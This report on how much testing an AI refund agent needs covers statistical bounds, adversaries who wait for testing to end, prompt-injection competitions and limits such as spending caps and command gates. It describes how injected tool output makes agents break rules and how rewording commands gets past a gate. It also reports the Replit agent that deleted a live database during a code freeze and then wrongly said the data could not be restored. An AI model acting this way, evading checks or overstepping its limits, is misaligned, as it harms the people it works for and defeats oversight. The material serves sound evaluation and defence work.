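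That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. More common events take far less driving to test. The cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

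Ten years later, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). This is very close to the 275 million, but the calculation also assumes no deaths. The data are much more informative about crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than its human benchmark, a difference of 47 crashes. All of Waymo's driverless miles came after the company had decided to remove the driver, so they couldn't have informed that decision.

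### What the bound assumes

The formula treats each trial as an independent draw from the work the agent will do later. A real test can depart from this in several ways, most of which make the true bound worse than the calculated one.

**Independence.** Suppose the owner writes 30 refund claims and has a model reword each one 100 times, and the agent handles all 3,000 correctly. The bound is 0.1% if these count as 3,000 independent trials, but 9.5% if the agent treats every version of a claim alike, because the owner then has only 30 trials. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two, since rewording does change some decisions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly warns against counting several pages of one bank statement, or several invoices from one supplier's template, as independent. Claims from a single day can also share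 a cause, such as a courier's lost van, so the owner should spread the trials over several weeks.

Trials should represent the conditions in which the system will work. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to the study reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Results from Phoenix alone would have overstated the benefit in San Francisco. Likewise, a shop that tests its agent in a quiet month may learn little about how it will handle the weeks after Christmas.

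Even a representative sample can miss a rare type of claim. If the agent always mishandles refunds on gift cards, and these are 0.3% of claims, a random sample of 299 has a 41% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, if 300 consecutive claims include no new type, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future claims will be of an unseen type. *Bellman Language Models* uses this reasoning to decide when to stop collecting conversations, and restarts the count if the mix of tasks changes.

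**An unchanged system.** If the owner changes the model, the instructions or the refund policy, the trials no longer describe the agent that will pay refunds to customers. After one small correction, most of the evidence from 2,995 trials will often still be relevant, but the owner has no simple way to tell how much, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. A sensible compromise is to rerun all the old trials automatically and also grade a fresh sample.

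The bound depends on correct grading, because a trial counts as clean whenever the grader finds nothing wrong. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's clerk missed wrong refunds at the same rate, 299 approvals in a row would show only that the clerk rejects fewer than 1% of refunds. The agent's true error rate could be as high as 7.4%, or 74 wrong refunds a day.

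Taneja and Weber see a related problem in any promotion rule based on approvals, because the record reflects both the agent and the reviewer. They know of no way to separate the two from approvals alone. The owner could do so by having a second person regrade a sample without seeing the clerk's decisions, or by planting wrong refunds to measure how many the clerk misses. If the clerk catches half of them, the owner should double the bound.

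### An adversary who waits for the test to end

The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent look safe during the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can protect against an attacker who waits to act until the agent has passed and nobody is checking it. Until then, the evaluator observes the same behavior as they would without an attacker, so the compromised agent passes any test as often as a sound one would.

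The proof gives a figure for the damage. Suppose that

- H is the number of unchecked actions after the test,
- v is the failure rate under attack,
- c is the failure rate without an attack, and
- s is the chance that the test passes an agent nobody is attacking.

The expected number of extra failures is then H × (v − c) × s. If a trick raises the share of wrong refunds from 1% to 5%, and the test passes sound agents 90% of the time, a month of 30,000 unchecked refunds would include about 1,080 extra wrong ones. The formula doesn't include the length of the test, so a longer test helps only if it makes sound agents less likely to pass, which defeats the test's purpose.

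Singh tested the idea on simulated banking tasks in which the attacker could insert instructions into the output of the agent's tools. The agent passed the assessment in all 48 runs. Each run then continued with four more tasks, once with the attack switched on and once with it off. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model, and current agents might resist these attacks better. The proof still applies to any model if the attacker has some method that works against it.

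The attacker needs to know roughly when the test ends and to keep its access afterwards. In another experiment, an AI model playing the attacker saw only an unreliable signal of whether the test was still running. On average, it put the chance that the test had ended at 7% while it was still running and at 74% afterwards. Customers of the refund shop could probably also tell that the test had ended, for example if refunds arrived within seconds at three in the morning.

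Continuing to check an agent after the test can reduce violations. When Singh kept a statistical monitor running and permanently stopped the agent once violations became too frequent, the average number of violations over 24 planned tasks fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule. Much of this reduction came from the agent carrying out only about 12 of the 24 tasks. Per task carried out, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor never stopped an agent that wasn't under attack. But it needed an accurate record of each violation, which the shop would have only if somebody kept checking refunds.

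### What 40 failed attempts can show

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a clean record means the agent never succeeded. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same clean record can support very different conclusions, depending on what happens when an attempt fails.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 evaluation in which Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a model could carry out tasks that might help it spread by itself. One task had four milestones, which an agent would have to pass in order. The researchers started each model 10 times from a prepared position just before each milestone, and every model failed all 40 of its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might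 exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, though a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. It drops to 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

With 40 failures spread evenly over the milestones, the zero-failure bound gives a worst-case success rate of about 8.8% at each one for the full-reset calculation. An agent that loses all its progress after a failure has to pass four milestones in a row, and its chance of doing so from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. With 169 attempts there are 166 possible starting points, so the total chance stays just below 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and above 1% in 11.

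An evaluator needs more failed test attempts if failure doesn't erase progress, and the difference grows with the number of attempts the system will make. To show that a system has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test attempts if failure erases progress and about 16 million if it doesn't.

These results depend on two assumptions that the 40 attempts can't test. One is that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the positions it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. The other is that no hidden factor can make several milestones easy at once. Suppose a set-up that occurs 8.8% of the time lets the agent pass every milestone. With two milestones and two attempts, its chance of finishing would be 8.8%, while multiplying the separate rates would give 0.8%. The original evaluation tested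 Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, so its results aren't evidence of what current models can do.

To cheat the refund agent, a dishonest customer might need to get past an identity check, invent a believable complaint and persuade the agent to overlook an earlier refund. If a refusal locks the account, the customer has to start again, but if they can open a new chat, they can use what they learned from each failed attempt to make the next one easier. The owner should therefore test the agent against people who can try repeatedly and remember what worked, because a thousand clean single attempts could greatly understate the risk.

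## Does model size predict readiness?

Larger models usually complete more tasks, but they aren't always more careful or consistent, and some are easier to trick than smaller ones. Whether the shop owner can reasonably use model size in place of some testing therefore depends on what the owner wants to know. Testing an agent properly can take thousands of graded trials, so this shortcut would save a lot of work. With it, the version of the agent that runs on a frontier model might need only a brief check, while the laptop version would need the full test.

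### What engineers found about program size

Long before language models existed, software engineers asked whether a program's size predicts how often it fails, since a longer program has more places for mistakes. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, wrote that the few proposed measures of a program's complexity in practice measured only its size, and that nobody had established a useful relationship between such measures and dependability, which covers reliability, safety, availability and security. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a 1998 review by Fenton and Neil, which concluded that models using only size and complexity could not predict defects accurately. Engineers can predict reliability well, but they need a reasonable amount of data on failures in representative use, which is roughly what the shop's trials would provide.

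Littlewood attributed much of the variation in dependability to how hard the problem was. Software that controls an aircraft in real time is probably harder to get right than accounting software, whatever their lengths. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) accepted size as a rough indicator of complexity and warned that nobody may fully understand a very complex system. They also pointed out that a clean record in one setting is usually weak evidence of dependability in another, even a similar one.

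Unlike lines of code, though, a model's parameters aren't written by hand, and adding more usually makes the model more capable, while adding lines to a program mostly creates more opportunities for mistakes. The older finding therefore doesn't show that model size is uninformative, but it is a reason to ask for measurements, which several research groups have now made for AI models.

### Completing a task and avoiding harm

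Suppose someone tells a household robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but putting it in a drawer also keeps it away from the child. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, used situations like this to measure how well models plan and how well they avoid danger. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks, and they ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. Each model received a formal description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, but no indication of which actions were dangerous. A program checked each plan, so the results don't depend on another model's judgment.

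The researchers used three measures:

- F, or feasibility, is the share of tasks in which the plan reaches the goal, safely or not.
- S, or safety, is the share in which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger.
- SI, or safety intention, is the share in which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work.

To calculate SI, the program supplies whatever each action needs to go ahead. For example, a plan that puts the knife in a closed drawer without opening the drawer first fails on feasibility but still counts as an attempt to avoid the danger.

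Eighteen of the models were open, with published sizes from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while their safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. For each tenfold increase in parameters, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points on average, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by only 4.5. The table shows some of the results, and its last column is the difference between F and S.

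| Model | Total parameters | Plan works (F) | Avoids danger (SI) | Works safely (S) | Works but is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 21.7% | 55.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 51.4% | 46.4% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| The same, with reasoning | 671 billion | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
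| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Not published | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

The three measures are related by a simple approximation:

S ≈ F × SI.

A plan has to work and avoid the danger. If these were independent, the chance of both would be the product of the two rates. For the DeepSeek model with reasoning, that product is 0.993 × 0.569, or 56.5%, very close to the observed 56.3%. Across all 23 models, the product accounts for about 99% of the variation in S, though it is less exact in the middle of the range. For the largest Llama model, it gives 27.3%, but only 21.6% of the plans were both workable and safe.

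Because SI barely changes with size, larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work. But when F rises and SI stays near 50%, the share of plans that both work and cause harm also rises, from 0.5% for the smallest Llama model to 30.9% for the largest. A robot can't complete a plan that doesn't work, so the smallest model's poor planning limits the harm it can cause. The refund agent could have the same problem. A customer might ask for a refund on a missing parcel, then mention at the end of the message that it arrived yesterday. An agent that has become better at issuing refunds, but no better at noticing such details, will wrongly refund this customer more often.

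Three proprietary models did much better at avoiding danger. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. All three reason in writing before they answer, but two open models that also do this reached only about 57%. Two other proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, ran without reasoning and scored 50.3% and 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods made the difference, but developers publish too little about them to confirm this. On the trend for open models, closing the gap through size alone would take a model with about 200,000 trillion parameters. This figure isn't a forecast, but it shows how flat the trend is.

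Reasoning also explains the highest feasibility scores better than size does. The model that planned successfully in 99.3% of tasks managed 51.4% without reasoning, slightly less than a Llama model with fewer parameters. But reasoning doesn't always help. When two Qwen models used it, feasibility fell by 9 points in one and 22 points in the other.

Some of the flatness in SI may come from how the measure treats very weak models. The program skips actions that don't exist in the task, so a plan made of invented actions can avoid danger by doing nothing. This effect is probably small, because when the researchers read a sample of 50 plans, their judgment of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger matched the score every time. The models date from November 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved on either measure.

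The models had more trouble recognising breaches of privacy and social norms than physical hazards. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of the others, which are the kind a shop's refund agent will mostly face. In another experiment, the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks. The smaller GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety fell by 22.9 points, a drop that a shop owner who looked only at completed tasks would have missed.

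DESPITE tests whether a model can infer a danger that nobody has stated. A shop can state many of its rules, and stating rules greatly reduced unauthorised actions in the coding tests described earlier. The less complete the refund policy is, the more the shop depends on the model's ability to infer what nobody has stated, which is the ability that improves least with size.

### Tasks with many steps

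Size has a clearer benefit when a task takes several steps, although the larger models eventually fail too. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks with answers that a program could check exactly. Among the six open models, which ranged from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, per-step reliability (the chance that any one step goes right) tended to rise with size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.36, so size accounted for only about 13% of the variation (0.36 squared).

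The task most like an agent's work was to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each link in turn. The table gives the share of runs in which each open model reached the end.

| Model | Parameters | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
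| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

With two steps, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well as one almost 100 times larger. With eight steps, the three largest models succeeded in at least 67% of runs and the others in at most 13%. With 16 steps, every model did badly and the 7-billion-parameter model did best, though this may be luck. All the figures are multiples of a fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs.

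A test with short tasks could therefore make a small model look as good as a large one. A refund takes about five steps, and size made a big difference to these models on tasks of around that length. But these models are old, and current models of every size may handle longer chains of steps. The owner can check by adding claims to the test that need more steps than usual, such as one for an order with three partial deliveries and an earlier exchange.

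Mittal also found that the average share of correct steps fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. A constant per-step error rate, like the 1% in the earlier calculation, would then understate the errors in later steps.

Keeping the history short made performance decline faster, which suggests that the growing amount of text the model has to read is not the cause. Shortening the history may have removed information that the agent still needed, as happened with Yue's inbox, when condensing the history removed the instruction to wait. A larger model presumably couldn't follow an instruction that had been removed either.

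The study has one author and used artificial tasks. Its projections for well-known benchmarks also don't follow from its own figures. It projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The measured results are more useful than these projections.

### Consistency, robustness and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, safety and the calibration of stated confidence, three of their four dimensions of reliability, generally improved in larger models. Consistency, the fourth, often became worse, and smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones on it. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so it is less likely to solve it the same way twice.

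All 15 models are proprietary, and their developers don't publish parameter counts. So "size" here has to mean something like a model's rank in its product line, with Claude Haiku below Claude Opus. A higher-ranked model may also have had better training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

The consistency formula may account for part of the small models' advantage. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64 for outcome consistency. If its success rate rises to 50%, its score falls to zero, and the score returns to 0.64 only at 90%. A model can therefore look less consistent because it has started to succeed at tasks it always used to fail. To allow for this, the owner could compare the two refund agents only on claims that both usually get right. If the laptop version still varies less, that is a real advantage, because two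 customers with the same claim are more likely to get the same answer.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability, too, improved less than their accuracy. An owner who chose the frontier version for its higher accuracy would still have to run the same claims through it several times.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

An agent that reads customers' messages also has to resist instructions hidden in them. Two large public competitions tested this, and neither found that bigger or more capable models were reliably safer.

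The first ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of rule. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to it.

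The organisers found limited correlation between a model's resistance to attack and its size, its capability or the computation it used while answering. GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times as large as GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities but differed substantially in resistance.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which is a possible source of bias, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

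More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31 between the attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. With only 13 models, chance could easily produce a correlation this strong (p = 0.3). The correlation also measures the link between attack success and capability rather than size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

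The pattern was more consistent among Anthropic's models, where the rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, an older model whose name suggests a higher tier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than raw capability. An owner could reasonably use such results to choose between developers, but not to assume that any frontier model will resist attacks.

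These rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in a shop. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and real attackers usually know less. But real attackers may be able to try many times. Even at 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of the differences in training. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, did this with Qwen3, a series of open models from Alibaba. They ran agents on simulated banking, travel and office tasks and measured how many ordinary tasks each agent completed and how often hidden instructions succeeded.

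| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.7% | 18.7% |

The smallest model has by far the lowest attack rate in the last column, but it also completed only about one ordinary task in ten. An attack often requires the agent to carry out several steps correctly. Zhu and Yang warn against treating the low rate as evidence of robust safety, since the model may have failed at the attacker's task as it did at most ordinary ones.

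The 14-billion-parameter model completed almost as many ordinary tasks as the 4-billion-parameter model, but attacks succeeded against it less than half as often, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. The larger model may be better at telling instructions from other text, or the attacks may have suited the smaller model, which was the researchers' standard target. Either way, risk first rose with size and then fell, so an owner who knew only the parameter count couldn't have ranked the three models correctly by risk.

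The shop can check whether the laptop version resists attacks or is unable to carry them out. In a test copy of the shop's system, the owner could tell the agent to do what an attacker would want, such as paying a refund to a different account. If the agent can't do it, its clean record against attackers is mostly due to inability. That inability might still protect the shop today, but the protection could disappear when the owner installs a better model.

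### The case for small specialised models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents rely on large models far more than they need to. It says that much of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted tool call, and that a small model can do this more cheaply and is easier to train for one job. It recommends keeping large models for work that needs general reasoning or open conversation. The paper doesn't test its argument experimentally, and most of its authors work at the chip maker NVIDIA. But a task that repeats 1,000 times a day, with three tools and one policy, fits its description of narrow, repetitive work well.

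Later tests give the argument partial support. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) tested their own system for managing energy use in buildings. An orchestrator model plans the work and assigns each step to a specialist agent. The researchers tried models of five sizes in each role, in a total of 3,975 runs. The choice of orchestrator mattered most. With a strong commercial model as the orchestrator, small specialists did nearly as well as large ones. Large specialists could do little when a weak orchestrator gave them the wrong task.

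The results didn't always improve with size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 50.9% of its runs perfectly, compared with 46.2% for one with 4 billion. The smaller model was also less likely to fail completely. Jiang and colleagues think it simply followed instructions, while the larger one tried to improve on the plan but wasn't good enough.

A 30-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse than a 9-billion-parameter one in several set-ups. The researchers suggest this may be because the larger model was more likely to time out or crash on a busy server, which is unrelated to how well it reasons, or because the two models came from different families. A customer waiting for a refund is affected whether the model misunderstands the claim or the laptop runs out of memory, so the owner should count both as failures.

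The small models are still not qualified to act alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that gets half its runs completely right is far below the standard the shop needs, even if a larger model does worse. The commercial models kept their accuracy between 91% and 95% as tasks became more complex, while several of the local models got much worse. The experiment supports giving a small model a narrow step in a plan made by something more capable. In the shop, a person could perhaps write a fixed procedure instead.

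Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, makes a stronger claim for small models while promoting Skillware, the author's own product. Skillware gives agents tested pieces of code, so a model only has to choose one and fill in its inputs. On the author's benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 without Skillware and 88.0 with it. Without it, the frontier models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 scored 80.0 and 79.0.

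The headline comparison gives Skillware only to the small model. Frontier models also gained 18 to 20 points when they used it, which would put the two in this comparison at about 98, still well ahead of the small model. Features built into Skillware, such as a preview before an irreversible action, also raise the score. Without an independent test, the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general idea is still plausible, because a small model that is given working code doesn't have to write it, which is the part it does worst. Both versions of the refund agent have this advantage, since their payment code is already written.

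### Size as a starting estimate

The length of a task can matter more than the size of the model. In Mittal's test, Qwen2.5 72B completed every four-step chain, but its success rate fell from 87% on eight-step chains to 13% on 16-step chains. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, which is about nine times as large, fell from 67% to 27%. The two models were no more than 20 points apart at either length. Each figure comes from only a few runs, but an owner would probably learn more from testing a model on realistic refunds than from its parameter count.

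Size can still serve as a prior, an estimate the owner makes before testing and revises as results come in. Suppose an agent is either good, with an error rate of 0.1%, or poor, with an error rate of 2%. Based on what the owner knows about larger and smaller models, the owner gives the frontier version an 80% chance of being good and the laptop version a 40% chance. Bayes' rule gives the revised chances after a series of independent trials without an error.

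| Clean trials | Chance that the frontier version is good | Chance that the laptop version is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 30 | 88% | 54% |
| 100 | 96% | 82% |
| 299 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The starting estimate still makes a large difference after 30 trials, but almost none after 299. By then, the owner has nearly as much reason to trust the laptop version as the frontier one. The starting figures are invented, and a real agent could have any error rate, but in general, evidence about the task itself gradually replaces whatever the owner assumed from the model's size.

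The starting estimate is most useful for planning the tests. If time is short, the owner might try the frontier version first because it is more likely to pass. The owner might test the laptop version on more claims with many steps and more oddly worded messages. For the frontier version, the owner might repeat identical claims more often and look harder for ways around the payment tool. Laws use compute thresholds in a similar way, to select models that deserve a closer look.

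The 80% estimate also applies only to competence at the task. It doesn't cover resistance to hidden instructions, where the developer's training seems to matter more, or the ability to notice dangers that nobody has mentioned. Each of these needs its own test. The owner may not know the size of the frontier model, in which case the estimate is based on the model's price, its benchmark scores and its maker's reputation.

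For rare actions, such as the monthly deletion of old records, the starting estimate matters for much longer. A year provides only 12 real trials, so an owner who then lets the frontier version delete records alone is relying mostly on the belief that large models are competent. If that belief is wrong about refunds, the error can last a few days and cost a few hundred dollars, but if it is wrong about deletions, the owner may find out only after losing the records.

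## Which limits on action reduce the evidence needed?

For rare actions, such as the monthly deletion of old records, the shop can't collect enough clean trials in a reasonable time. The owner could change the delete tool so that it moves records to an archive for 30 days before erasing them. Somebody could then undo a wrong deletion in a few minutes, so the owner would need to know much less about the model, whatever its size. But the owner would have to know that the archive works, that the agent can't empty it, and that somebody would notice missing records within 30 days.

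This is usually a good trade, because a limit in ordinary software is easier to check than a language model, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. For example, a rule that rejects refunds above $50 takes a line or two of code, which a programmer can read and then test with amounts just below and just above the limit.

### The most the refund agent can lose

The owner can calculate the worst case without knowing anything about the model:

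maximum loss = cap per refund × number of refunds before someone notices and stops the agent.

At 1,000 refunds a day, a fault that lasts 30 days could cost $1.5 million. Customers usually make 1,000 claims a day, but a faulty agent could issue refunds faster, so the owner also needs a cap on the number of refunds, set high enough that a busy day doesn't trigger it. The table assumes that each check catches the fault.

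| Limits in force | Most refunds before detection | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per refund, daily check, no cap on number (one refund a second) | 86,400 | $4,320,000 |
| $50 per refund, daily check, at most 1,200 a day | 1,200 | $60,000 |
| $50 per refund, hourly check, at most 150 an hour | 150 | $7,500 |
| $10 per refund, hourly check, at most 150 an hour | 150 | $1,500 |

An owner who could absorb a loss of $7,500 doesn't have to prove that a sudden disaster is very unlikely. The owner still needs trials to test for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong could lose $1,000 a day in ways an hourly check would miss.

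A lower cap also reduces the number of trials needed. An owner who would accept losing $100 a day to wrong $50 refunds needs 1,497 clean trials, as calculated earlier. If half of the day's refunds are for $10 or less and the agent handles only those, the same $100 covers 10 wrong refunds in 500. That is an error rate of 2%, which requires 149 clean trials. The clerk would still have to handle the other 500 refunds, which is more than eight hours of work a day.

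### Replit's deleted database

An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't lower the maximum loss, because the agent may not follow it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

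A twelfth warning to the agent would probably not have helped, because the app used one database for both development and live data, the agent could change it directly, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform. The maximum loss was therefore the whole database, whatever instructions the agent had. An instruction can also drop out of an agent's working history, as happened when an agent was working on Summer Yue's inbox.

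Within days, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy. A user no longer has to know whether the model will follow an instruction to freeze changes, at least for data in that database.

Some changes can still reach the live database. If the agent removes a column from the development database, the live database also loses that column when the user publishes the next version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. The protection then depends on a person reading a warning, which is much weaker evidence of safety than a database the agent can't write to.

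### What each kind of limit guarantees

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats this access as something a user delegates, perhaps for only a few seconds. An agent that passes access to another agent can narrow it but not widen it, so if the first agent may edit proposals but not budgets, the second can't edit budgets either. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving agents no standing access for high-stakes actions. After several independent checkers approve a request, the system grants temporary authority for one action on one resource, such as shutting down a particular server.

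Under either scheme, the refund agent couldn't change a delivery address or read the payroll. It could still pay the wrong customer, because its access is for making payments.

Isolation protects only what is outside the agent's sandbox. The refund agent needs access to the payment system, so isolation can protect the payroll on the same network but not the refund money.

Spending and rate caps limit the total an agent can spend. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that they work well for rules about which tools an agent may use, how often and with what values, but they can't establish whether a parcel went missing. The owner can still choose caps that match likely abuses. A $50 cap per order would stop an agent from splitting a larger refund into several payments, and a cap per customer would stop one person from using up the day's allowance.

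Some limits give people time to stop or reverse an action. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days before erasing it permanently, and also lets users restore a database from scheduled backups. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours so that the clerk could cancel it, but this protects the shop only if somebody looks at the refunds in that time. Delay is useful in more cases than reversal, because nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read.

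The owner can also separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. For example, the payment tool could accept only an order number and look up the price and original payment card itself. A customer who writes that a manager has approved $500 then can't change the amount or the destination, even if the agent believes the message. But the customer might still persuade the agent to refund an order that doesn't deserve it. Ibrahim and Li argue that prompt instructions can't reliably prevent such manipulation once an agent has powerful tools, which is a good reason to restrict the tools first.

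### A gate with fixed rules

OATS, Taneja and Weber's runtime gate, checks each command just before the agent runs it. It sorts commands into 33 fixed action classes by matching them against patterns. If a command fits several classes, the most severe one counts, and if it fits none, it goes into a general class for shell commands. Twenty of the classes can become automatic once the agent has met a trial threshold, but the other 13 never do, however many clean approvals the agent collects.

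OATS classifies commands without a language model, unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It uses only the command itself, so nothing the agent has read can change the result. When Taneja and Weber ran 200 commands through two copies of the gate with different histories, the copies' classifications matched for every command.

They also tested the gate on an agent installing published skills, which are sets of instructions for agents. All the skills had passed the registry's security scans, but each described an action from one of the 13 classes. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the 53 skills, and the gate stopped it every time. This is encouraging, though 23 out of 23 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%.

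The gate did much worse on reworded commands. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in several ways without changing their effect, the gate recognised an average of 52% across the types of rewriting, or 75% if every command counts equally. They say OATS isn't designed to withstand someone who knows its rules and tries to evade them. OATS also checks one command at a time, so it can't detect harm from several harmless-looking commands combined.

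A dangerous command that the gate doesn't recognise can end up in the general class. If a person approves everything in that class, they may catch it, but if the operator has made the class automatic, the command runs unreviewed. The rule that 13 classes never become automatic therefore covers only the commands that the gate recognises as belonging to them. Operators have a strong reason to make the general class automatic. In the test with skills, the gate interrupted the work 3.2 times per skill, and letting ordinary commands run unattended would have reduced this to 0.5.

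OATS also runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that can run shell commands could change the settings that switch the gate on. For the laptop version of the refund agent, the owner should put the payment limits somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the payment company's system.

### Independent confirmation of the facts

A gate that sees only the command can't know whether the refund is due. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal deals with this by requiring outside evidence for each high-risk action. It works in four steps:

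1. The agent states what it wants to do. A central hub gives the request a unique number and lists the facts that somebody must confirm.
2. The agent asks a separate authority to confirm each fact. Each authority signs its answer, together with the request number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, and applies a fixed policy. If anything is missing, it refuses.
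4. If the policy allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

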